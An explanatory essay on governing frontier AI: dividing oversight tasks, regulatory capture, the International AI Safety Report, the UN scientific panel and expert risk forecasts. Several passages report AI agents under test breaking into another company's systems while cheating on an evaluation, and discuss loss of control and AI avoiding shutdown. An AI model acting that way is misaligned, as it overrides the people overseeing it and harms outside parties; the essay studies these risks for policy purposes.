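# Checks on Powerful AI Systems: Who Should Identify the Risks and Who Should Enforce the Limits

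## The four tasks of oversight and who could do them

Oversight of advanced AI means deciding what a powerful AI system may do, checking whether it stays within those limits, and stopping it if it does not. The systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a small number of companies, called developers, train them. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, runs most of the tests on it, and earns money from selling it. Other dangerous industries no longer leave so much to the manufacturer. A drug company, for example, does not decide alone that its drug is safe enough to sell. For AI, governments, companies and scientists still disagree about who should hold which of these oversight powers.

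The disagreement became urgent in 2026, largely because models had begun to act on their own. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that more autonomy means less oversight, because an AI agent can work on a problem for days without human involvement. In June the US government suspended two of Anthropic's Claude models, and in July AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By September several leading executives wanted a coordinated slowdown, while others, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

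### One model, four tasks

Oversight involves four tasks: naming the risks, setting the limits, checking compliance and enforcing the limits. The last three match a common definition of regulation. Scott's *Analysing Regulatory Space* (2001) describes regulation as any process that establishes norms, monitors behaviour and holds that behaviour within acceptable limits. Naming the risks comes earlier, and it causes little trouble in a mature industry such as aviation, where nobody disputes that aircraft can crash. In AI, people disagree about what the risks are. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown.

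Suppose a developer trains a model called Tern that is very good at finding flaws in industrial software. A panel of university scientists identifies the risk that a stranger could use Tern to attack a water utility's pumps. The legislature sets a limit, banning the release of any model that produces a working attack in more than 5 percent of attempts. An independent auditor makes 200 attempts with Tern and gets 14 working attacks, or 7 percent. A regulator then forbids the release until the developer has fixed the problem. If the developer thinks the auditor ran the test incorrectly, a court hears the appeal.

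Suppose the developer does all of this itself. Its safety team lists the risks, and since none of the company's customers runs a waterworks, the list may leave out pumps. If pumps are included, the company picks the limit, and it can defend 10 percent about as easily as 5. Its testers give Tern fewer attempts and poorer tools than a determined attacker would have, and they measure 3 percent. If the result is still over the limit, the executives who would have to delay the launch are the same people who would lose sales to a rival. All of this can happen without bad faith. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold (the stated level at which a duty begins).

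Giving all four tasks to one government agency removes the commercial motive, but the agency could still list a harm because a minister dislikes the company, set the limit at zero, and then judge the complaint against its own decision. Splitting the tasks can also go wrong. If the developer names the risks and public bodies do everything else, Tern passes every test without anyone cheating, because nobody has thought to test it on pumps.

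### Possible, likely, acceptable

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual stages of risk management, the discipline that engineers use for reactors and medical devices. Planning sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification produces a list of risks, analysis estimates how severe and how likely each one is, and evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria. Mitigation reduces the risks that are still too high. The international standards body ISO defines risk identification as "finding, recognising and describing risks", which includes their sources, the events they could lead to, the causes and the possible consequences.

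A group of specialists works through a description of the system with structured prompts. In a hazard and operability study, they apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process and ask what would happen if it deviated in that way. For a failure mode and effects analysis, they break the system into its elements and ask how each could fail. In a fishbone analysis, they start with an accident and trace its causes. The group records its results, assumptions and methods in a risk register so that someone else can check the work.

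For Tern, a group that starts with stopped pumps and works back to the causes might list the model's skill with industrial code, a tool that gives it internet access, a sign-up page that asks for no identification, and a utility with old software. Only the first is a capability of the model. Yet Ziosi and colleagues found that many developers' safety frameworks (their published rules on which dangers they test for and what they do about them) concentrate on what a model can do or tends to do, and cover how people will deploy it less systematically. The older techniques also work less well on a general-purpose system, because nobody can list its uses in advance. Records of past accidents help only somewhat, because many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that drew public attention. Whoever keeps the register therefore has a good deal of discretion.

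Once a harm is on the list, people still have to judge whether it is possible, how likely it is, and whether they should accept it. Arguments about AI often confuse these three judgements. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, part of a 1983 National Academies report on how US agencies judge chemicals, separates them. Hazard identification determines whether a substance can cause a disease at all, which is in theory a yes-or-no question. Risk characterisation estimates how much disease it will cause at the doses people receive. Risk management is the choice of what to do about it, which requires value judgements about how much risk is acceptable and what cost of control is reasonable.

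The auditor's 14 working attacks show that Tern can do the harm, at least under test conditions. They are little help in estimating how likely the harm is, which depends on how many users would try, how many utilities run the flawed software and how fast an operator would notice. Both possibility and likelihood are mainly technical questions. But suppose analysts expect one serious attack in fifty years. Whether that is tolerable depends on values, and no further measurement will settle it. The decision involves weighing the risk against Tern's help to utilities in finding and repairing the same flaws, and the people who drink the water are mostly not the people who profit from the model.

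The qualifier "in the main" matters because, as the committee concedes in *Recommendations*, a later chapter of the National Academies' 1983 report, risk assessment can't be completely free of policy. Where data are missing, the assessor has to choose among several plausible assumptions, and preferring the cautious one is a policy choice. The committee still wanted agencies to distinguish explicitly, in writing, between the scientific findings and the political and economic considerations. If people merely suspect that economics shaped the science, the assessment loses credibility and the decision can lose legitimacy.

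Older industries state openly, as a number, how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than any individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds show whether a harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that make it likely. Tern's 5 percent limit has the same defect, because it contains no estimate of how often anyone would attack a pump. Choosing 5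 rather than 1 was a judgement about acceptability, but because the limit looks like a measurement, the legislature may not have noticed it was making one.

### Who could do what

No candidate has everything it would need to do all four tasks well: knowledge of the model, access to it, independence from its developer, public legitimacy and the power to act.

| Candidate | Main strength | Main weakness | Most useful for |
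|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | They know the model best and have full access to it. | They profit from its release. | Naming risks, first checks |
| Their employees | They see trouble before any outsider does. | Their employer controls their pay and much of what they may reveal. | Naming risks, raising alarms |
| Academic scientists | They have expertise and usually no product to sell. | They seldom get full access to unreleased models and can compel nobody. | Naming risks, estimating likelihood |
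| Paid auditors | They can examine records and controls from the inside. | The company they examine often pays them. | Checking |
| Security agencies | They know what real attackers want and can do. | They work in secret, so outsiders cannot test their conclusions. | Naming and checking security risks |
| Regulators | They can demand evidence and order changes. | They depend on developers for much of their information. | Detailed limits, checking, enforcing |
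| Courts | They are independent, and their rulings bind. | They wait for a case, which often comes after the harm. | Enforcing, hearing appeals |
| Legislatures | Voters elected them to make choices about values. | They act slowly and have little technical expertise. | Setting limits |
| The affected public | They bear the harm and so have a strong claim to a say. | They have no access and little leverage. | Judging acceptability |

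Critics tend to underestimate the case for leaving much of the oversight work to developers. *Risk Regulation, Management*, a paper written for the Bristol Inquiry, a British public inquiry into children's heart surgery, lists the usual strengths of self-regulation. The regulators are experts, they know what their peers will regard as reasonable, and they gather information cheaply. The paper adds that people are often suspicious of the arrangement anyway. Inside AI companies, employees outside management also have relevant knowledge. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether their most advanced internal models can be released safely. An outside body would have had trouble raising that question because it would not have seen the models.

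Expertise carries less weight in deciding which risks are acceptable. Experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigned primary responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers and to governing bodies such as regulators, but judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable. The people who would be harmed are therefore mostly not the ones making the decisions. In KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*, the communication scholar Isabelle Freiling argues for broad public debate, which she says would give regulation legitimacy, and compares rule-making by AI companies to letting Exxon decide how to regulate oil.

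The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has used advisory committees whose members were supposed to both have expertise and represent interested groups. According to the National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, when these committees reviewed risk assessments, the meetings usually turned into policy debates and did little to evaluate the science. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes separating the tasks more clearly. Governments would set the priorities, because many of the choices are value-laden, and developers would have to buy regulatory services from private regulators that the government licenses. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) The private regulators would compete on technical methods, but also for developers' business, so the scheme depends heavily on how strict the licensing is.

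### The instruments, from mild to drastic

Whoever holds the tasks needs tools, and the tools differ in how far they reach into a developer's business.

1. A voluntary commitment is a public promise. The developer of Tern says it will let outsiders test the model, and it can change its mind. Under the US arrangement that TVW describes, intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release only because developers agree to it.
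2. Disclosure obliges the developer to publish something, such as its safety framework. A reader who knows about waterworks may then notice that pumps are missing.
3. An incident report tells an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The information is concrete, but it arrives after the event.
4. An audit sends an independent body in to see whether the developer's controls and claims hold up.
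5. Pre-release approval, also called licensing, keeps the model off the market until an authority has reviewed it. Delay now costs the developer money, whereas under the milder instruments it mostly costs the public safety.
6. An emergency shutdown takes away a model that people already use, along with whatever they have built on it.

An oversight measure's name is a poor guide to how much it constrains developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed US framework built around a mandatory evaluation before release by CAISI, a federal testing centre. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the centre has the staff and tools to keep up. An office needs only a few people to receive incident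 reports, but to judge Tern before its launch, it needs testers roughly as good as the developer's own.

The National Academies wanted independent scientists to review an agency's risk assessment before the agency took any major action. When a hazard called for immediate action, they wanted the agency to act first and submit its written assessment for review promptly afterwards. Even when the review came first, the scientists' verdict would not bind the agency, which has to answer for its own decisions.

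### Capture

Any of these bodies can be captured, which means bent towards the interests of the companies it checks. Rules can be captured in the same way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's classic statement of the idea: "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test, which The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces. Regulation must move away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and the industry must cause this by its own "intent and action". A rule that happens to suit a large developer does not meet that test. Carpenter admits in ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define, and he suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed. That helps less with AI, where legislatures have only begun to act.

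*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not involve bribery or any other corruption. An agency that relies on a developer for data, test access and future recruits can come to share the developer's view of what is reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* names three conditions that make capture more likely, all of them present in AI: fast innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Capture can also begin before any rules exist. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that deskilling and addiction get too little attention, attributes current safety priorities partly to company-led initiatives.

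Critics also fear that the largest developers will welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot meet them. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against a "safety cartel", though he thinks many of the companies' safety views are sincere. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* is more sceptical that this will happen, noting that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out and that many other interest groups could try to sway a central AI regulator. Moss and Carpenter conclude from recent research across industries that capture varies in degree and takes more than one form, so it is useful to ask how far a given regulator has been captured and on which decisions.

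Scott argues that when authority is dispersed, a company has trouble even working out whom to capture, which is a reason to spread the four tasks over several bodies. But separate bodies are harder to coordinate. The National Academies found that assessors cut off from policy-makers may not know which options to assess, and that policy-makers may not learn how weak the evidence is. Their survey of US agencies also found no clear evidence that moving the scientists to a separate office kept policy out of the science.

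## How scientific panels and expert surveys rank the risks

Two groups of scientists come closest to providing an official list of AI risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first, which writes an international report on AI safety that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England. He also co-chairs the second, a panel of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025. Both groups can name risks but cannot set a limit or stop a model, and no authority has to answer them, whereas the EU's scientific panel can send its warnings to a regulator. They also describe most dangers separately, without saying which matters more. Surveys and forecasting tournaments give comparable figures, but well-informed people disagree so much that the ranking can depend on which group is asked.

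### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments do not choose who writes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate representatives to an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A separate team of over 30 people writes the text under Bengio and two lead writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", so a government or company can object to a paragraph but can't strike it out. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

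The text mostly reports disagreement as a fact about the field. It notes, for example, that economists disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy, and that nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even of the chair. This allows people with very different opinions to contribute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject the use of extinction probabilities in policy, yet Narayanan served as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. However, the list of contributors doesn't show who objected to what.

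The International AI Safety Report recommends no policy. Its stated aim is to gather evidence so that others can decide, which is roughly the separation between assessing and managing risk that the National Academies wanted in 1983. The reason is probably also diplomatic, since China, India, Saudi Arabia and the EU all nominated advisers and would struggle to agree on a law. The United States is not on the list of nominating countries. The report does describe a choice policymakers face, which it calls the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

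The 2026 edition covers eight risks in three groups, using evidence published before December 2025.

| Group | Risk | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime | Many documented cases of scams, blackmail and intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common they are |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Works in experiments; real-world use exists but is not widespread |
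| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; in one competition an agent found 77 percent of the flaws in real software |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices; practical barriers are hard to assess |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability | Fabricated facts and faulty code persist at rates too high for many critical uses |
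| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | No effect on overall employment so far; some signs of less demand for early-career workers in exposed jobs |
| Systemic risks | Human autonomy | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking; some users of companion apps become lonelier |

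Bengio's team made a judgement about priority in choosing which risks to include, though the order of the rows is not a ranking. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, the team narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, on the grounds that scientific understanding is most limited there and that the UN panel would cover more of the rest.

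### The UN panel

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN panel's 40 seats, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them, and the Secretary-General recommended a list. The General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against, according to the United Nations record of the session. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States had asked for the vote because it objected to the panel's creation. The lack of US support is a serious political weakness for the panel, since American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. It makes the panel's findings easier for the US government to ignore, even though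 it does not make the science any worse.

The members come from universities, companies, civil society, government and international organisations, as Minkara explains on the UN's Washington site. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or anyone else. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, helped pay for the work.

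The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It describes the text as a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Like Bengio's other group, the panel has a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it. The United Nations (2026) says a full report will follow in 2027 and lists seven areas of work, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety.

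The wider remit brings in harms that a study of frontier AI could easily miss, such as bad translation. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". That mistake could kill a patient even if no model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold. But the General Assembly barred the panel from covering military AI, so its list omits autonomous weapons, whatever the members think of them. The panel also says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about some subjects, including AI's effect on jobs, how much it helps non-state groups make biological weapons, and whether the more than 40 types of governance instrument the panel counted work.

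An annual report has trouble keeping up with AI progress. The panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, that length grows three- to eightfold between editions. The General Assembly therefore allowed the panel to issue shorter briefs. The first, on the break-in at Hugging Face, came out in September, about two months after the event.

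In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the panel's sister report that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September, Bengio said that the three conditions for it (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together in a real system, according to the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Part of the change reflects new evidence. The agents in the July incident had pursued a goal that nobody had assigned, cheating on an evaluation, according to the text of the brief in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. But the definition also changed. In February, loss of control meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The September brief defined it as humans being unable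 to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the agents, so the July incident does not meet the February definition, but it comes much closer to the September one. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable.

The two groups should not count as two independent opinions. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and advised the other report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), produced by a partly different group for the China-based World Internet Conference, gives a clearer order of priority. It puts misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and failures in critical systems first, all of which have already caused considerable harm. It judges catastrophic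 risks insufficiently understood and calls for "forward-looking assessment". Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were among the contributors, so industry also took part in this ranking.

A risk that ranks low on that list can still call for substantial protection. Where consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds fixed in advance and a way to shut the system down. For frequent, fast-spreading harms, they want quick containment. Their approach lets a government prepare for a catastrophe without first settling how probable it is.

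### What surveys and tournaments found

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for probabilities directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16 percent.

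Other respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 percent, double the median for the broader question. The narrower question should have produced a lower figure, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both describe one consistent view. A government that wanted to base policy on the median would have to choose between the two questions. About 15 percent of the people contacted took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

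Respondents to the same survey also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 percent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion was second, at 79 percent. Two scenarios tied at 73 percent: dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. AI researchers who give extinction a probability of 5 percent may therefore still worry a good deal about more ordinary harms.

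In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, ran a tournament comparing the forecasts of 80 experts with those of 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on earlier questions about politics and economics. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The median estimates for the period up to 2100 were as follows.

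| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The two groups agreed that AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. For catastrophes short of extinction, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first and the specialists ranked AI first, so the ranking a government got would have depended on which group it asked.

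The participants spent months on these questions, forecasting first alone, then in teams from their own group, and then in mixed teams. They could earn money for writing arguments that persuaded others, but the groups' median forecasts hardly converged.

The institute then tried again with a smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. For eight weeks in 2023, they read each other's arguments, talked to outside experts and looked for near-term events that would change their minds. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to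 0.12 percent. The most useful near-term question the researchers found was whether an evaluation body would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point on average.

The disagreement came more from different views of how the world usually changes than from misunderstanding, since each side could describe the other's position. The sceptics expected slow progress, many obstacles and time for people to respond, and thought that an extraordinary claim needed much stronger evidence. The worried participants found it natural to expect that a more capable competitor, something like another species, would displace people unless someone prevented it. The two groups were much closer on the chance of a very bad outcome over a thousand years, so much of their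 disagreement was about timing.

In 2025 the institute set up a panel of experts that it surveys repeatedly about AI. The early results show a similar spread of opinion, though a narrower one. On average, the experts gave about a 23 percent probability to very rapid progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and 28 percent to slow progress, in which it remains a useful assistant. These forecasts are about capability, so they are little help in deciding which harm to address first.

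### A ranking that flips

The size of these disagreements matters because officials often compare risks by expected loss, the cost of an event multiplied by its probability. Suppose Risk A, say a wave of AI-assisted fraud, would cost $10 billion and has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. Risk B, an attack that cripples several countries' infrastructure, would cost $10 trillion. If one group of experts puts its probability at 0.1 percent a year, its expected loss is $10 billion a year, ten times that of Risk A. If another group puts it at 0.001 percent, the expected loss is $100 million, a tenth of Risk A's.

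The two risks tie if the probability of B is 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000, per year. An official therefore needs only good reason to think that the probability is above or below that figure. Unfortunately, some experts put it above and others below.

The ranking of A and B depends on which type of average is used, so a statistician's choice of method could set national priorities without anyone noticing. The ordinary mean of the two estimates is 0.0505 percent, which makes B about five times worse than A. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by powers of ten, is exactly 0.01 percent and makes A and B equal. With the ordinary mean, an official who gave the worried group only a 10 percent chance of being right would still rank B slightly above A, since a large loss multiplied by a small weight is still large.

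The ranking also depends on how much spending would reduce each risk. If a $200 million programme would halve either risk, it would save $500 million a year on A. On B, it would save $5 billion a year by the worried group's estimate and $50 million by the other group's. The government could justify funding the work on A, but it would have to choose between the two estimates before funding the work on B. A $20 million measure that also halved B would pay for itself on either estimate.

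### The record so far

Checking past forecasts could help settle such disputes. By 2025, enough questions from the 2022 tournament had answers for the Forecasting Research Institute to do this. AI had progressed faster than most participants expected. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 percent. Bengio and colleagues record that leading systems reached the gold-medal standard within the year before their 2026 edition. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the superforecasters had given about a 9 percent chance to the result that AI achieved by mid-2025, and the experts about 21 percent.

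Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. That is some reason to discount low estimates of AI risk that depend on slow progress, but little reason to discount other low estimates, because a person can expect rapid gains in mathematics and still think that companies will keep their models under control. The institute found no clear relation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, and across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasts of timing have also shifted. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047.

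Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score because there are so few events to check them against. For Risk B, the chance of thirty years without an attack is 97 percent if the annual risk is 0.1 percent, and 99.97 percent if it is 0.001 percent. After thirty such years, both groups would claim that events had borne them out, but the evidence would barely distinguish between them. An attack would be strong evidence for the worried group's estimate, but it would come too late to help rank the risks.

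### Should experts set the priorities?

The argument for letting them do so has four premises:

1. Money, testing time and officials' attention are limited, so some risks have to wait.
2. The order should depend on how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.
3. Experts judge likelihood and severity better than other people do.
4. Nothing about the experts' position makes it wrong to rely on their judgement.

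The argument that experts should rank the risks assumes that resources are limited and that the ranking should depend on likelihood and severity. Few people would deny the first assumption. The second is less secure because it leaves out who bears the harm and whether they agreed to it, and people may reasonably refuse to treat a risk they chose like one that a company imposed on them. Most of the dispute, however, is about the experts themselves.

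In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. There are no past cases to count, as insurers count accidents, and no well-tested theory to calculate from, as astronomers use physics to predict an asteroid's path. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and a good record on frequent events doesn't prove skill at predicting unprecedented ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such estimates are feelings expressed as numbers and that governments should not base costly restrictions on them.

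Defenders reply that governments can't avoid an estimate, since an official who spends nothing on Risk B is treating it as too unlikely to matter without stating a figure. That is true, but it shows only that the official needs to think about B, not that 0.1 percent is a better estimate than 0.001 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a ranking by expected loss is worth little when the inputs differ a hundredfold. The sensible response is to look for measures that are worth their cost under both estimates, as the $20 million programme was, and to ask for stronger evidence before adopting those that are worth it under only one. Bengio himself wants scientists to separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*).

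Even with good data, scientists risk error whenever they treat a hypothesis as true or false. The philosopher Heather Douglas discusses this risk in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using dioxin, a toxic pollutant, as her main example. Pathologists who examined slides of liver tissue from the same exposed rats counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, which would burden industry with unnecessary rules, while leaving them out makes it more likely that a real danger is missed and the public's health suffers. The data can't settle which mistake is worse, so Douglas argues that scientists have to consider the consequences of error when they classify the evidence.

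AI researchers also face borderline evidence. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. If they had required proof that the models did help, the same test results would not have justified any safeguards. Choosing between those two standards is a value judgement about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. California's legislators responded to limited evidence by requiring developers to disclose more of it.

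One reply, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1956, is that scientists should report probabilities and let officials decide what to do. This works well for the last step, where the UN panel can say how likely a harm is and a minister can say how much risk is acceptable. But somebody has to decide which incidents count and which experiments to trust before anyone can report a probability, and a minister can't redo all of that. Douglas's argument doesn't make expert assessments arbitrary, since values should not make a scientist see a tumour on a clean slide. It does mean that experts who set priorities are making some public choices, and they should write those choices down so that others can challenge them.

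### Paid experts and worried insiders

The people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that sell them. Governance researcher Kristy Loke, in Tom's Hardware, calls it "very suspicious timing" that American companies began asking for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks the companies are genuinely worried about safety and also worried about their business. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated in September that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. A rule that treated open models as especially dangerous would protect some people from misuse, but it would also protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's income.

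Industry money can bias an expert's judgement in either direction. A company gains from exaggerating a danger if the resulting rules hurt its rivals, and from playing it down if the rules would delay its own product. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN panel, said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her remark could reflect a scientist's caution or an executive's interest. So readers can't correct for the bias by raising or lowering every figure that comes from industry.

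Excluding company scientists would remove the conflict of interest but also much of the knowledge. It would be better to let them give evidence and have people without a stake in the result decide the final wording. The International AI Safety Report comes fairly close, since developers review drafts and the independent writers decide what to change. The UN panel includes at least one company executive as an author and relies on her personal promise of independence, which deserves some weight but can't be checked by an outsider. Independent forecasters are also useful, because a superforecaster with no shares in an AI company has no obvious reason to skew the estimate. The large gap between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates might come partly from such interests, but it might equally come from knowledge that outsiders lack or from the kind of person who chooses to work on AI risk.

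Warnings from employees need the same scrutiny. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Such a letter is best read as testimony, which a court would assess by asking what the witnesses saw, what they stand to gain or lose, and whether anyone can confirm it. Employees may have worked with unreleased models, watched safety tests being cut short or heard how managers discuss a launch, and they are better placed than any panel to report on such things. They may also risk their careers by speaking, which is some evidence that they are sincere. But they may own shares in their employer, which would lose less from a pause that applied to every company than from one it adopted alone.

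Unlike a survey, even a letter with many signatures can't show what the typical employee believes, because only people who agree with it sign. Direct knowledge of a laboratory is also of limited help in forecasting what will happen to humanity. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September that the people building AI think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over, The Straits Times reported. The warning is valuable evidence of what some colleagues say in private, but as a probability it has the same weaknesses as every other estimate of its kind. The proper response is to give outsiders access to what Coxon and the signatories have seen.

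### The public and the harms of today

Members of the public have no such access, but surveys can show which risks concern them. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) put similar questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Job losses worried 56 percent of the public very much, but only 25 percent of the experts. Similar shares of both groups were highly concerned about inaccurate information, at 66 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts.

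The public and experts may disagree about jobs without the public having misread the evidence. The UN panel says that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about employment. The two groups may also be considering different questions, since an expert may think of total employment in twenty years while a translator thinks of next year's rent. Ranking risks by national loss would address only the expert's question.

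Some critics say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms people already suffer. This can be true of institutions. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy when it narrowed its scope, and a regulator that assigns twenty staff to test for biological weapons has fewer left to investigate a biased hiring tool. But the evidence suggests that such talk does not reduce public concern about existing harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. They remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured opinions, and ministries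 may behave differently when they divide a budget.

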